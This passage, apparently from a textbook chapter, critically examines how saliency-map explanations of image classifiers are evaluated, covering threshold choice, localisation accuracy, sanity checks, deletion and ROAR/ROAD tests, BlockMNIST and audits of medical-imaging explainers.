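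Research on weakly supervised object localisation showed how thresholds affect published results. In this task, researchers train a network only on labels such as "duck" and then use its saliency map to find the duck. The standard procedure is to scale the map, apply a threshold and draw a box around the largest connected group of pixels that remains. The box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a box drawn by a person is at least 0.5.

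A small change in the threshold can greatly change the box. If a faint strip separates two bright patches, lowering the threshold until the strip appears joins the patches into one group, and the box then covers both.

After the CAM paper of 2016, a series of new methods tried to make maps cover whole objects instead of their most distinctive parts. Reported localisation accuracy, which also required the right label, rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on photographs of birds and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues argued in 2020 that these gains were illusory. Many papers had used a fixed threshold, usually 0.2. The best threshold depends heavily on the data and the network, so a fixed one can favour some methods over others. Other researchers had tuned their settings on the test images, and one paper had set the threshold after "observing a few qualitative results".

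Choe and colleagues gave CAM and five newer methods the same number of images with known object locations for tuning, and tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method. They then scored every method at its own best threshold:

MaxBoxAcc = max over τ of (share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 at threshold τ).

None of the five was a major improvement on CAM. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces results from a later version of this measure, averaged over three datasets and three networks. CAM averages 61.2, and the newer methods range from 59.2 to 60.9. The textbook calls CAM the best method on average, but the margins are small, and one newer method scores slightly higher on ImageNet. The results better support the conclusion that most of the apparent progress over three years disappeared when every method had a suitable threshold and equal tuning.

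Choe and colleagues also proved that sometimes no threshold can separate an object from its background. Suppose ducks usually appear on water and their feet are rarely visible. Water is then better evidence for the label "duck" than feet are, so an accurate map gives it a higher weight. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. The map may still be a good explanation of the network even though it can't outline the duck.

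### Choosing a threshold without boxes

Bae, Noh and Kim (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, proposed setting the threshold relative to a percentile of the map's values. A single extreme value affects this threshold less than one set as a fraction of the maximum.

Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, criticised Choe and colleagues' procedure because picking the best threshold requires bounding boxes for the test images, which someone using the method in practice wouldn't have. When Murtaza and colleagues selected networks by classification accuracy and set thresholds with Otsu's method, localisation accuracy fell considerably. Otsu's method places the threshold at a break in the weights, which may not match the object's edge.

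Their alternative uses existing software to draw rough boxes on a separate set of images, then finds one threshold that suits those boxes. This was about as accurate as using human-drawn boxes. The best possible threshold is a fair basis for comparing maps, but Murtaza and colleagues' procedure better estimates the accuracy a user would get.

A third approach averages over thresholds. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports localisation accuracy averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and also at particular thresholds. Averaging prevents anyone from picking a favourable threshold, but it includes thresholds that no sensible user would choose.

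### Seven explainers on skin lesions

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used a similar average to compare seven explainers on a ResNet-18 that classified close-up photographs of skin as melanoma or not melanoma. The network's accuracy was 91.75%, but it detected only 60% of the melanomas. Aksoy applied each explainer to 500 photographs, scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, and binarised it at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. At each threshold, Aksoy measured the IoU between the highlighted area and an outline of the lesion. Each explainer's overall score is the area under its curve of IoU against threshold.

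The explainers included LIME, Grad-CAM and four versions of integrated gradients (IG). The seventh, XRAI, adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image.

| Explainer | Area score | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.184 | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| LIME | 0.141 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.115 | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
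| Blur IG | 0.098 | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Guided IG | 0.097 | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Ordinary IG | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its IoU never changes. The other explainers' maps shrink as the threshold rises, and LIME overtakes them. A paper that reported results at only one of these thresholds could therefore have recommended either XRAI or LIME, depending on the threshold.

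Aksoy attributes LIME's constant score to "diffuse, uniform attribution distributions" and concludes that a single threshold evaluates LIME reliably. A simpler explanation is that LIME's map was already binary, so every threshold between 0 and 1 selected the same pixels. The area score fits this explanation. The thresholds span a range of 0.9, and 0.9 times LIME's unrounded IoU of 0.1565 is 0.1409, the area Aksoy reports.

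LIME therefore had a hidden threshold, because the number of segments to show had already been set, either by someone or by default. A different number would probably have given a different IoU. Aksoy lists LIME's sample count, kernel width and regression penalty, but not the number of segments or the minimum weight.

The area score also favours binary maps, because a binary map has the same IoU at every threshold, while a graded map's IoU falls well below its best at some thresholds. At a threshold of 0.3, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad's version of integrated gradients both overlap the lesion better than LIME does, yet LIME has the higher area score.

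Aksoy calls the measure "threshold-free", but it still depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose a map has three pixels with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the lesion covers the first two. The area score is about 0.66. Squaring the weights to 1, 0.25 and 0.01 keeps the pixels in the same order but lowers the score to 0.55. A single extreme weight has a similar effect, because scaling by the maximum pushes the other weights towards zero. MaxBoxAcc doesn't have this weakness, since applying the same increasing function to every scaled map only moves the best threshold.

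For each explainer, Aksoy calculated how far the area score lies above or below the IoU at one threshold, as a percentage of that IoU. For ordinary integrated gradients, the area score is 32.9% below the IoU at 0.3 and 202.7% above the IoU at 0.7, a difference of 235.6 percentage points. The difference is large mainly because the IoU at 0.7 is tiny. The paper claims that the threshold can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points", but this figure doesn't describe rankings, and ordinary integrated gradients comes last at all three thresholds.

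All the overlaps are low. Highlighting the entire photograph would give an IoU equal to the lesion's share of the image, which Aksoy's figures for lesion size imply averages at least 0.08. Ordinary integrated gradients scores lower than that at a threshold of 0.5, probably because its map consists of scattered pixels that cover little of the lesion. Lesion size also affects the other explainers' scores. Grad-CAM's area score rises from 0.046 for small lesions to 0.171 for large ones, so an average over all 500 photographs depends on the mix of lesion sizes.

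Even a perfect overlap with the lesion's outline would not show that a map is faithful. The network might recognise melanoma from one part of the lesion's border or from something on the surrounding skin. An accurate map would then have a low IoU with the full outline, and an explainer that simply outlined dark blotches would score higher.

### Comparing one binary map with another

Thresholds also affect studies that compare explainers. In *Explainability in AI-Based Applications* (2024), Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues used six methods to explain a vision transformer's classifications. They set negative weights to zero, binarised the maps with "dynamic thresholding" (they don't give the rule), and calculated the IoU for each pair of methods. Agreement was low except between closely related methods, such as LIME and a segment-based version of SHAP.

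Some of the disagreement could come from how much of the image each method highlights. If two explainers rank every pixel identically, but one map shows the top 5% and the other the top 20%, their IoU is 0.25. Grobrügge and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, the share of one highlighted area that lies inside the other. In this example, 100% of the smaller area lies inside the larger one, and 25% of the larger area lies inside the smaller one. Showing the same number of pixels for every method would more easily separate differences in ranking from differences in size.

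Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, examined how much such settings matter when researchers compare maps with human annotations. They used four explainers on two sets of artificial shapes, brain scans and chest scans. For each object, they derived four annotations from the same outline: the filled region, its boundary, a box and a point. They compared every map with every annotation, once using the graded weights and once with only the top 10% of pixels.

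Switching from graded weights to the top 10% of pixels often changed which annotation an explainer matched best. This happened for one of the four explainers on the flat shapes, one on the brain scans, two on the three-dimensional shapes and three on the chest scans. These proportions are rough because there were only four explainers and 50 annotated chest scans. They also don't measure whether the switch changes which explainer performs best. Still, two researchers with the same maps could reach different conclusions about whether an explainer finds regions or points, depending on which method they used.

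Karagoz and colleagues also varied the share of pixels shown from 1% to 100%. The "pointing game", which checks whether the pixel with the largest weight falls inside the annotation, was the most stable measure. It is stable almost by definition, because a threshold removes that pixel last. Overlap measures were moderately sensitive to the share shown, and the Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive. This is the greatest distance from any point of one shape to the nearest point of the other, so a single stray pixel can change it a lot.

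One of their measures for graded maps avoids both thresholds and scaling:

Σ_i A_i G_i / Σ_i A_i,

where A_i is the pixel's weight, assumed not to be negative, and G_i is 1 inside the annotation and 0 outside. This is the share of the total weight that falls inside the annotation. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change it. However, a map with one bright pixel inside the lesion gets a perfect score, so it can't replace a measure of coverage. Karagoz and colleagues emphasise that a good match with an annotation does not establish faithfulness, whichever measure is used.

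### How people judge highlights

People may not respond to saliency maps in the way that overlap scores suggest. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested three displays of Grad-CAM maps on 90 participants. A third saw binary masks, a third saw contour lines and a third saw heat maps. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with its object outlined, next to nine versions of the same saliency map with different thresholds or colour ranges. They selected every version that they thought captured the object well.

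When the overlap (IoU) between map and object was poor, the type of display made little difference. As the overlap improved, participants accepted more versions of the contours and heat maps than of the masks. Each 0.1 increase in IoU went with about 0.85 more accepted versions out of nine for contours, 0.80 for heat maps and 0.44 for masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people use the colours to discount weak areas. A faint patch beside a polar bear looks unimportant in a heat map but as important as the bear in a mask. Contours and heat maps did about equally well, though participants found contours more demanding.

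People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They accepted an average of 3.6 versions when the map extended well beyond the object and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. IoU doesn't reflect this difference, since a highlight that contains the whole object and is twice its size has an IoU of 0.5, as does one that covers only half the object.

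This preference could lead to misleading displays. A map that covers only a dog's ear may be accurate if the network relies on the ear, but a lower threshold would spread the highlight over the whole dog and probably please more viewers. Participants likewise favoured the lowest thresholds for maps that covered too little of the object, and higher ones for maps that covered too much. Their task was to match the object, not to show what the network used. But a developer who adjusts a threshold until the picture looks right is doing the same thing, and the final picture will hide any mismatch between the object and the network's evidence.

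## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier's score depends on. A faithful map may look implausible or not cover the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If a network labels the photograph "car" partly because of the road, a faithful map marks the road too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes the opposite case, a map that highlights a tumour even though altering the tumour hardly changes the prediction.

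Whether a map passes a test also depends on which meaning of "important" the test uses. For scorer one, 2A + B − 3C, and an image of a 4, the gradient is (2, 1, −3) and the contributions from a black baseline are (2, 1, 0). Both describe the formula correctly, but the contributions will do better on a test that blackens pixels, because the gap is already black and blackening it changes nothing. A correct map can therefore fail a test of faithfulness because it measures something different from what the test measures.

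### Replacing what the network has learned

If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying the learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests based on this idea. The first replaces the network's learned parameters (the numbers in its filters and connections) with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

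Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on an Inception network for photographs and on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways: the rank correlation of the maps' signed weights, the rank correlation of the absolute values of those weights, a comparison of edge directions, and SSIM, an index that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of corresponding patches.

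Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized, which fits Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation partly copies the image. In the label test, guided backpropagation still gave positive weight to most of the digit in an MNIST image of a 0, even though the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

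In integrated gradients and gradient times input maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of Inception had been randomized. The rank correlation of the absolute weights also stayed high, but the correlation of the signed weights fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop for integrated gradients, with a correlation near zero once the last layer is random.

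This effect can be large on digits. Suppose a digit has 150 inked pixels, and two networks give those pixels unrelated weights. With a black baseline, both maps give the other 634 pixels a weight of zero. The correlation of the signed weights is then about zero, but the rank correlation of the absolute weights is about 0.99 because the maps match on the blank pixels. A viewer shown only absolute values would therefore see the same digit in both maps.

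Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. They conclude that looking at a map is a poor way to judge whether it depends on the network.

If an explainer's maps don't change in these tests, they can't help debug the network, since they would look the same whatever the network had learned. Passing proves much less, because an explainer that drew new random noise for every map would pass both tests.

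### Is the test fair to guided backpropagation?

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so correct maps of a trained network and of a random network that merely responds to ink may both mark the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps on such a task are weak evidence about the saliency method, and they designed tasks on which the maps ought to differ.

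In one task, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For intact digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained network and one with random weights. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. A similar experiment with pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, gave the same result.

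These results show that guided backpropagation maps contain some information about the network, but they don't overturn the original finding. A user with an ordinary digit and an ordinary digit classifier still couldn't tell from the map whether the network was trained. Yona and Greenfeld also compared the maps by eye, on a few examples. More broadly, they seem right to conclude that if nearly every explainer can pass on a suitable task, the test is too weak to choose between them.

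Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures similarity. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the weights in matching patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the maps are noisy and the noise is unrelated, σ_AB is close to zero and so is the similarity. A noisy explainer therefore gets an excellent result, whether the change came from the network or from the noise. Gradient maps of ReLU networks are noisy in this way, so part of their success in the test may not be to their credit.

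Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its features when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the score depend on it, and the lake should stay blank in the map. When they randomised every layer of VGG-16 above layer 12, many features of the layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps remained, including blank areas over a lake and grass. In ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the raw scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original ones, because the network has connections that bypass each layer.

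This is a good reason not to rank explainers by how much their maps change when only the upper layers are random, but it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation maps barely change when the entire network is random.

Binder and colleagues compared explanation methods on two tests and got conflicting rankings. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test, but beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test that covered image regions with blurred patches and tracked the predicted probability. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence against the randomisation ranking. However, a method that traces the outlines of objects could do well in the patch test with any network that recognises objects, since covering the object usually lowers the probability.

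### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of whether the highest-weighted pixels affect the score. The deletion test removes pixels from highest weight to lowest and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map should produce a large area under the curve.

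Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the deletion score as

(1/N) Σ_k P_c(x with the k highest-weighted pixels replaced),

where N is the number of pixels and k runs from 1 to N. Each term uses the mask that a "show the top k pixels" rule would produce. The score is therefore an average over every possible top-k threshold, 784 of them for an MNIST digit, although software usually takes larger steps.

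The deletion score is an average, and it is a poor guide to the picture a viewer sees. If a display shows the top 5% of a digit's pixels, or 39 pixels, changing the order of those 39 can change the score by at most about 0.05. Changing the order of the other 745, which the viewer never sees, can change it much more.

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the weights, as Schinagl and colleagues point out. A map with one dominant pixel gets the same score as a map with nearly equal weights if the pixels rank in the same order. The scores therefore can't show whether a colour scale or a minimum weight represents the evidence fairly.

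The value used to fill in removed pixels can reverse the result. The table shows scorer one's raw score for a 4 after each of three removals, starting from a score of 3. The first removal order ranks pixels by their contributions relative to a black baseline, and the second ranks them by the absolute size of the gradient.

| Order of removal | Black fill | White fill |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, crossbar, gap | 1, 0, 0 (average 0.33) | 3, 3, 0 (average 2) |
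| Gap, upright, crossbar | 3, 1, 0 (average 1.33) | 0, 0, 0 (average 0) |

The contribution map scores better with a black fill and the gradient map with a white fill, but neither result shows that the lower-scoring map describes the formula incorrectly.

Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value in the deletion test and started from a blurred image in the insertion test. They write that deletion aims to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, and that blurring small regions doesn't achieve this. That is an odd aim for a test of explanations, because a pattern of grey pixels can fool a classifier without removing much evidence. Their own explainer, RISE, has an advantage in these tests because it also works by hiding pixels.

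Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Sorting pixels into a strict order has no useful gradient, so during training they use a soft ranking in which each item can partly occupy several ranks. They rank regions instead of single pixels and keep changing the grid, partly to prevent pixel-level artefacts from raising the scores. This precaution suggests that a map can score well for the wrong reasons, and a high score from an explainer trained on the test mainly shows that the training worked.

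### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion runs the network on images unlike any in its training data, so the score may drop because the images are unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. More than four fifths of the original drop therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from the loss of information.

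In their ROAR (remove and retrain) test, Hooker and colleagues computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-weighted pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy means that the map found pixels that the remaining ones could not easily make up for. They repeated this for five shares of pixels, from 10% to 90%, with five training runs each. As controls, they also tested a random choice of pixels and an edge filter, both of which ignore the network.

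The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels on two of their three datasets, photographs of food and of birds.

| Pixels removed first | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random choice | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge filter | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| Gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
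| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 8.3% | 12.4% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues say this held whatever share of pixels they removed, but in their full results guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when they removed only 10%. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worst. A variant that squares each noisy gradient before averaging did far better than everything else in the table.

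Part of the difference comes from the sign of the weights. Without squaring, a pixel with a strongly negative weight ranks last, so it is among the last to be removed even though the score responds to it. Squaring a single map ranks its pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. Dropping the sign, which is a display choice, was enough to move the three basic methods from below the random choice to slightly above it.

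Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a network identifies a digit from one of two strokes, either of which would be enough, and a faithful map marks that stroke. Once that stroke is removed, a new network can learn to use the other one, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy doesn't drop until all the redundant features are gone, which is why they test removing several different shares of the pixels. Even so, ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the images, and the original network may have used only some of it.

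### The shape of the hole

Surprisingly, a network can identify food with 83% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) offers a likely reason: the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the label. If a map marks all the ink in a 4 and the software fills those pixels with grey, a retrained network can recognise the digit from the shape of the grey patch.

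Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A map can therefore score badly in ROAR because its mask outlines the object clearly enough for the retrained network to identify the class.

Replacing the constant fill with a weighted average of each removed pixel's eight neighbours makes the fill harder to detect. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours have also been removed, the software solves the equations for all the removed pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averages.

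To test whether the new fill helped, they ranked eight explainers twice, once by removing the highest-weighted pixels first and once by removing the lowest-weighted first. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. With the constant fill, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so an explainer's place in one did not predict its place in the other. For example, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of four related methods in the first ranking and the best in the second. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

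The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-weighted pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-weighted were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one explainer, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR. It also tests the original network instead of a retrained one. Agreement between the two removal orders is only indirect evidence that ROAD measures faithfulness, because two rankings can share a bias.

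Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR is biased toward maps whose highest-ranked pixels are clustered together. They removed pixels from bird photographs without using any explainer, either scattered at random or in a single random rectangle. After they removed half of each image, retrained networks were 71.0% accurate with scattered pixels missing and 28.2% accurate with a rectangle missing. At 90%, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Because ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy as evidence of a better explanation, the random rectangle scores very well despite containing no information about the network. Hooker and colleagues observed that removing the pixels ranked highest by squared SmoothGrad tends to remove whole objects, so this bias may account for much of that method's success on ROAR.

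Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several explainers, or replaced each weight with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network or the image, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the network. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78, while replacing the weights improved them in 74 and 76. The comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of pixels.

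The result shows that a better ROAR or ROAD score alone isn't evidence of a more faithful explainer. The blurred maps aren't necessarily worse, because although blurring loses information, it could improve the ranking of pixels in a gradient map if it averages out noise that hides a real pattern. A fairer comparison would first blur all the maps to a similar degree.

### A digit beside a useless block

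All these tests lack an independent record of which pixels matter. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset that provides one. Each image consists of two 28 by 28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains the same kind of square pattern of lines in every image and gives no information about the label. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

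Networks trained on BlockMNIST classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and almost none of their predictions changed when Shah and colleagues blackened the block without the digit. A map of important pixels should therefore mark only the digit. However, the gradients were large on both blocks for a ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network with ordinary training. They were large only on the digit for adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to cause errors.

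Shah and colleagues call their explanation "feature leakage". In other images the digit appears where this image has the useless block, so the network has learned to respond to digits in both places. To test this, they made a second dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks then fell on the digit, not the useless block, as expected if the explanation is right.

They also proved a version of the claim. In their simplified dataset, an image is a row of d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, carries the signal, and the rest contain only noise. For a very wide network with one hidden layer and the largest possible margin between the classes, the gradient has the same size on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the others. The map correctly excludes the blocks that never carry the signal, but it doesn't show which block carries it in a given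 image.

The BlockMNIST result is strong evidence against treating a large gradient as a sign of where the evidence the network used is located, but it doesn't show that the gradient is wrong. The score might well change if part of a digit appeared in the useless block, and the gradient measures the response to small changes of this kind. The gap in scorer one has a large gradient for the same reason. Blackening the useless block tests something different, because a network's score can stay the same when one pattern is removed and still change when another is added.

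Shah and colleagues used ordinary datasets to compare networks retrained on only the highest-ranked pixels with networks retrained on only the lowest-ranked ones. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. The highest-ranked pixels were better for adversarially trained networks. They were also better for a fully connected network trained on house numbers without adversarial training. Like ROAR, these comparisons are sensitive to the shape of the mask, so BlockMNIST is the more convincing part of the study.

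### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast scan

Recent work on medical images shows that a test's design still strongly affects its result. Poolpol and colleagues evaluated seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as containing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The network was only moderately accurate (57% on 116 test scans).

The deletion test used four kinds of removal. Three filled the removed patches with a very dark value, a very bright value or the scan's minimum value. The fourth, attention masking, made the transformer skip the patches, so it needed no fill colour. The table shows the average area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for four of the methods and a random order.

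| Method | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine the transformer's attention values with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

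Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places in every column, and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking depends on the kind of removal, but the kind of removal has a larger effect on how the methods compare with chance. Even the best methods are barely distinguishable from a random order when pixels are filled with black, but are far ahead of it with attention masking. A researcher who used only the black fill might have concluded that none of the maps was faithful.

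The paper attributes the poor separation to fills that lie outside the normal range of brightness, and recommends attention masking. But the white fill was just as far outside that range and still separated the best methods from chance, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Attention masking has the advantage of not requiring a choice of colour, but producing larger differences doesn't by itself make a test more accurate.

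Plain attention maps are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM explains one chosen class. In a second comparison, Poolpol and colleagues made the gradient-based methods class-independent by averaging their maps over the three classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention. Much of Grad-CAM's lead over attention maps had come from explaining a specific class. The averaging may also have harmed the maps in other ways, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim it is the best way to make them class-independent.

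### Dense breasts and misplaced highlights

If highlights miss the lesion more often in one group of patients, the explainer may be failing for that group, or the classifier may be relying on something other than the lesion. Jaheen (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, an audit of mammography classifiers. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so it can hide them.

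The audit covered 1,345 mammograms with malignant lesions from 751 patients. Jaheen trained three kinds of convolutional network to distinguish malignant from benign lesions and explained the networks' raw scores with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on or near the lesion in 44% of the images of dense breasts and 58% of the other images.

A second measure compares the average weight per pixel inside and outside the lesion, using only positive weights:

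lift = log₂(average weight inside / average weight outside).

A map with no information scores 0 whatever the size of the lesion, and the score rises by one bit each time the ratio doubles. The full formula mixes in 1% of a uniform map to keep the score finite when the lesion gets no weight. The table gives the lift in dense breasts minus the lift in other breasts, before and after adjusting for differences between the cases, such as lesion type and size.

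| Explainer | Unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Most of the adjustment came from calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks that were more common in dense breasts and that maps located less well than solid masses. After the adjustment, only occlusion still had a statistically significant gap, and most of that gap came from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between explainers, all three gaps were about −0.2 and none was significant. The adjustment could also remove part of a real effect, because density may influence which types of cancer doctors find.

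Two controls tested whether the unadjusted gaps came from the images alone. The first was a map that uses no classifier and marks small spots brighter than their surroundings. Its lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there are less conspicuous. All three explainers had larger gaps, but after correction for the number of tests, only occlusion's gap was significantly larger than the map's.

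The second control used networks with random parameters. Their Grad-CAM maps showed no gap between dense and other breasts, and neither did the integrated gradients maps for the one type of network tested. This control avoids the problem with SSIM because it compares the sizes of two gaps instead of the appearance of two maps. The result makes it unlikely that the trained networks' gap comes from image structure that these explainers would copy from any network. It doesn't establish that the trained networks' maps are faithful, because noise would show no gap either.

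To test faithfulness, Jaheen removed between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels, using ROAD's method to fill them in. In 94% to 99% of the images, removing the highest-weighted pixels first lowered the score more than removing the lowest-weighted first. Comparing two removals from the same map probably reduces the bias towards blurry maps, since both removals tend to have similar shapes.

In the most direct test, which used no saliency map, Jaheen filled in the lesion and a narrow margin using the surrounding tissue, measured the drop in the score, and subtracted the average drop from filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The difference was smaller in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment, so the networks relied less on the lesion there. Some of the highlights that missed the cancer may therefore have accurately reflected the networks. All the images came from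 digitised film and contained a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so the result may not apply to screening with modern equipment.

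## What highlighted pixels say about what a model has learned

People often use a saliency map as evidence of what a classifier learned during training. The argument usually goes like this:

1. The map highlights certain pixels.
2. The classifier's score depends on the pixels that the map highlights.
3. If the score depends on a feature, the classifier learned during training that this feature is a sign of the label.
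4. Therefore, the classifier learned that the highlighted feature is a sign of the label.

Changing the minimum weight or colour scale can change which pixels stand out, so any conclusion drawn from them about what the model has learned depends on the display. The conclusion can be wrong even with a well-chosen display, because the model's score may not respond to the highlighted pixels in the way a viewer assumes, and it can depend on features that nothing in the training data connected to the label.

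### A 4 misread as a 9

In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) trained small networks to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. The network for 4s and 9s had 24 hidden units and a single output, the probability of one of the two digits. For a 4 it classified correctly, the saliency map was brightest on the upright and the crossbar. For a 4 it misread as a 9, the crossbar got little weight, while the upper part of the upright and the empty space beside it got more. Kumar calls this a "smoking gun" and concludes that the network made the mistake because it effectively ignored the crossbar.

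The crossbar is unlikely to be the feature that best distinguishes a 4 from a 9, because a 9 has a stroke in about the same place, at the bottom of its loop. An open 4 differs from a 9 mainly in the gap at the top. The highlighted empty space beside the upright may well be that gap, in which case the network was responding to the most informative part of the image.

A low weight on the crossbar also doesn't mean the network ignored it. If the maps show gradients, as the term "saliency map" usually implies, the score may have been saturated, as it is for the two strokes in scorer two.

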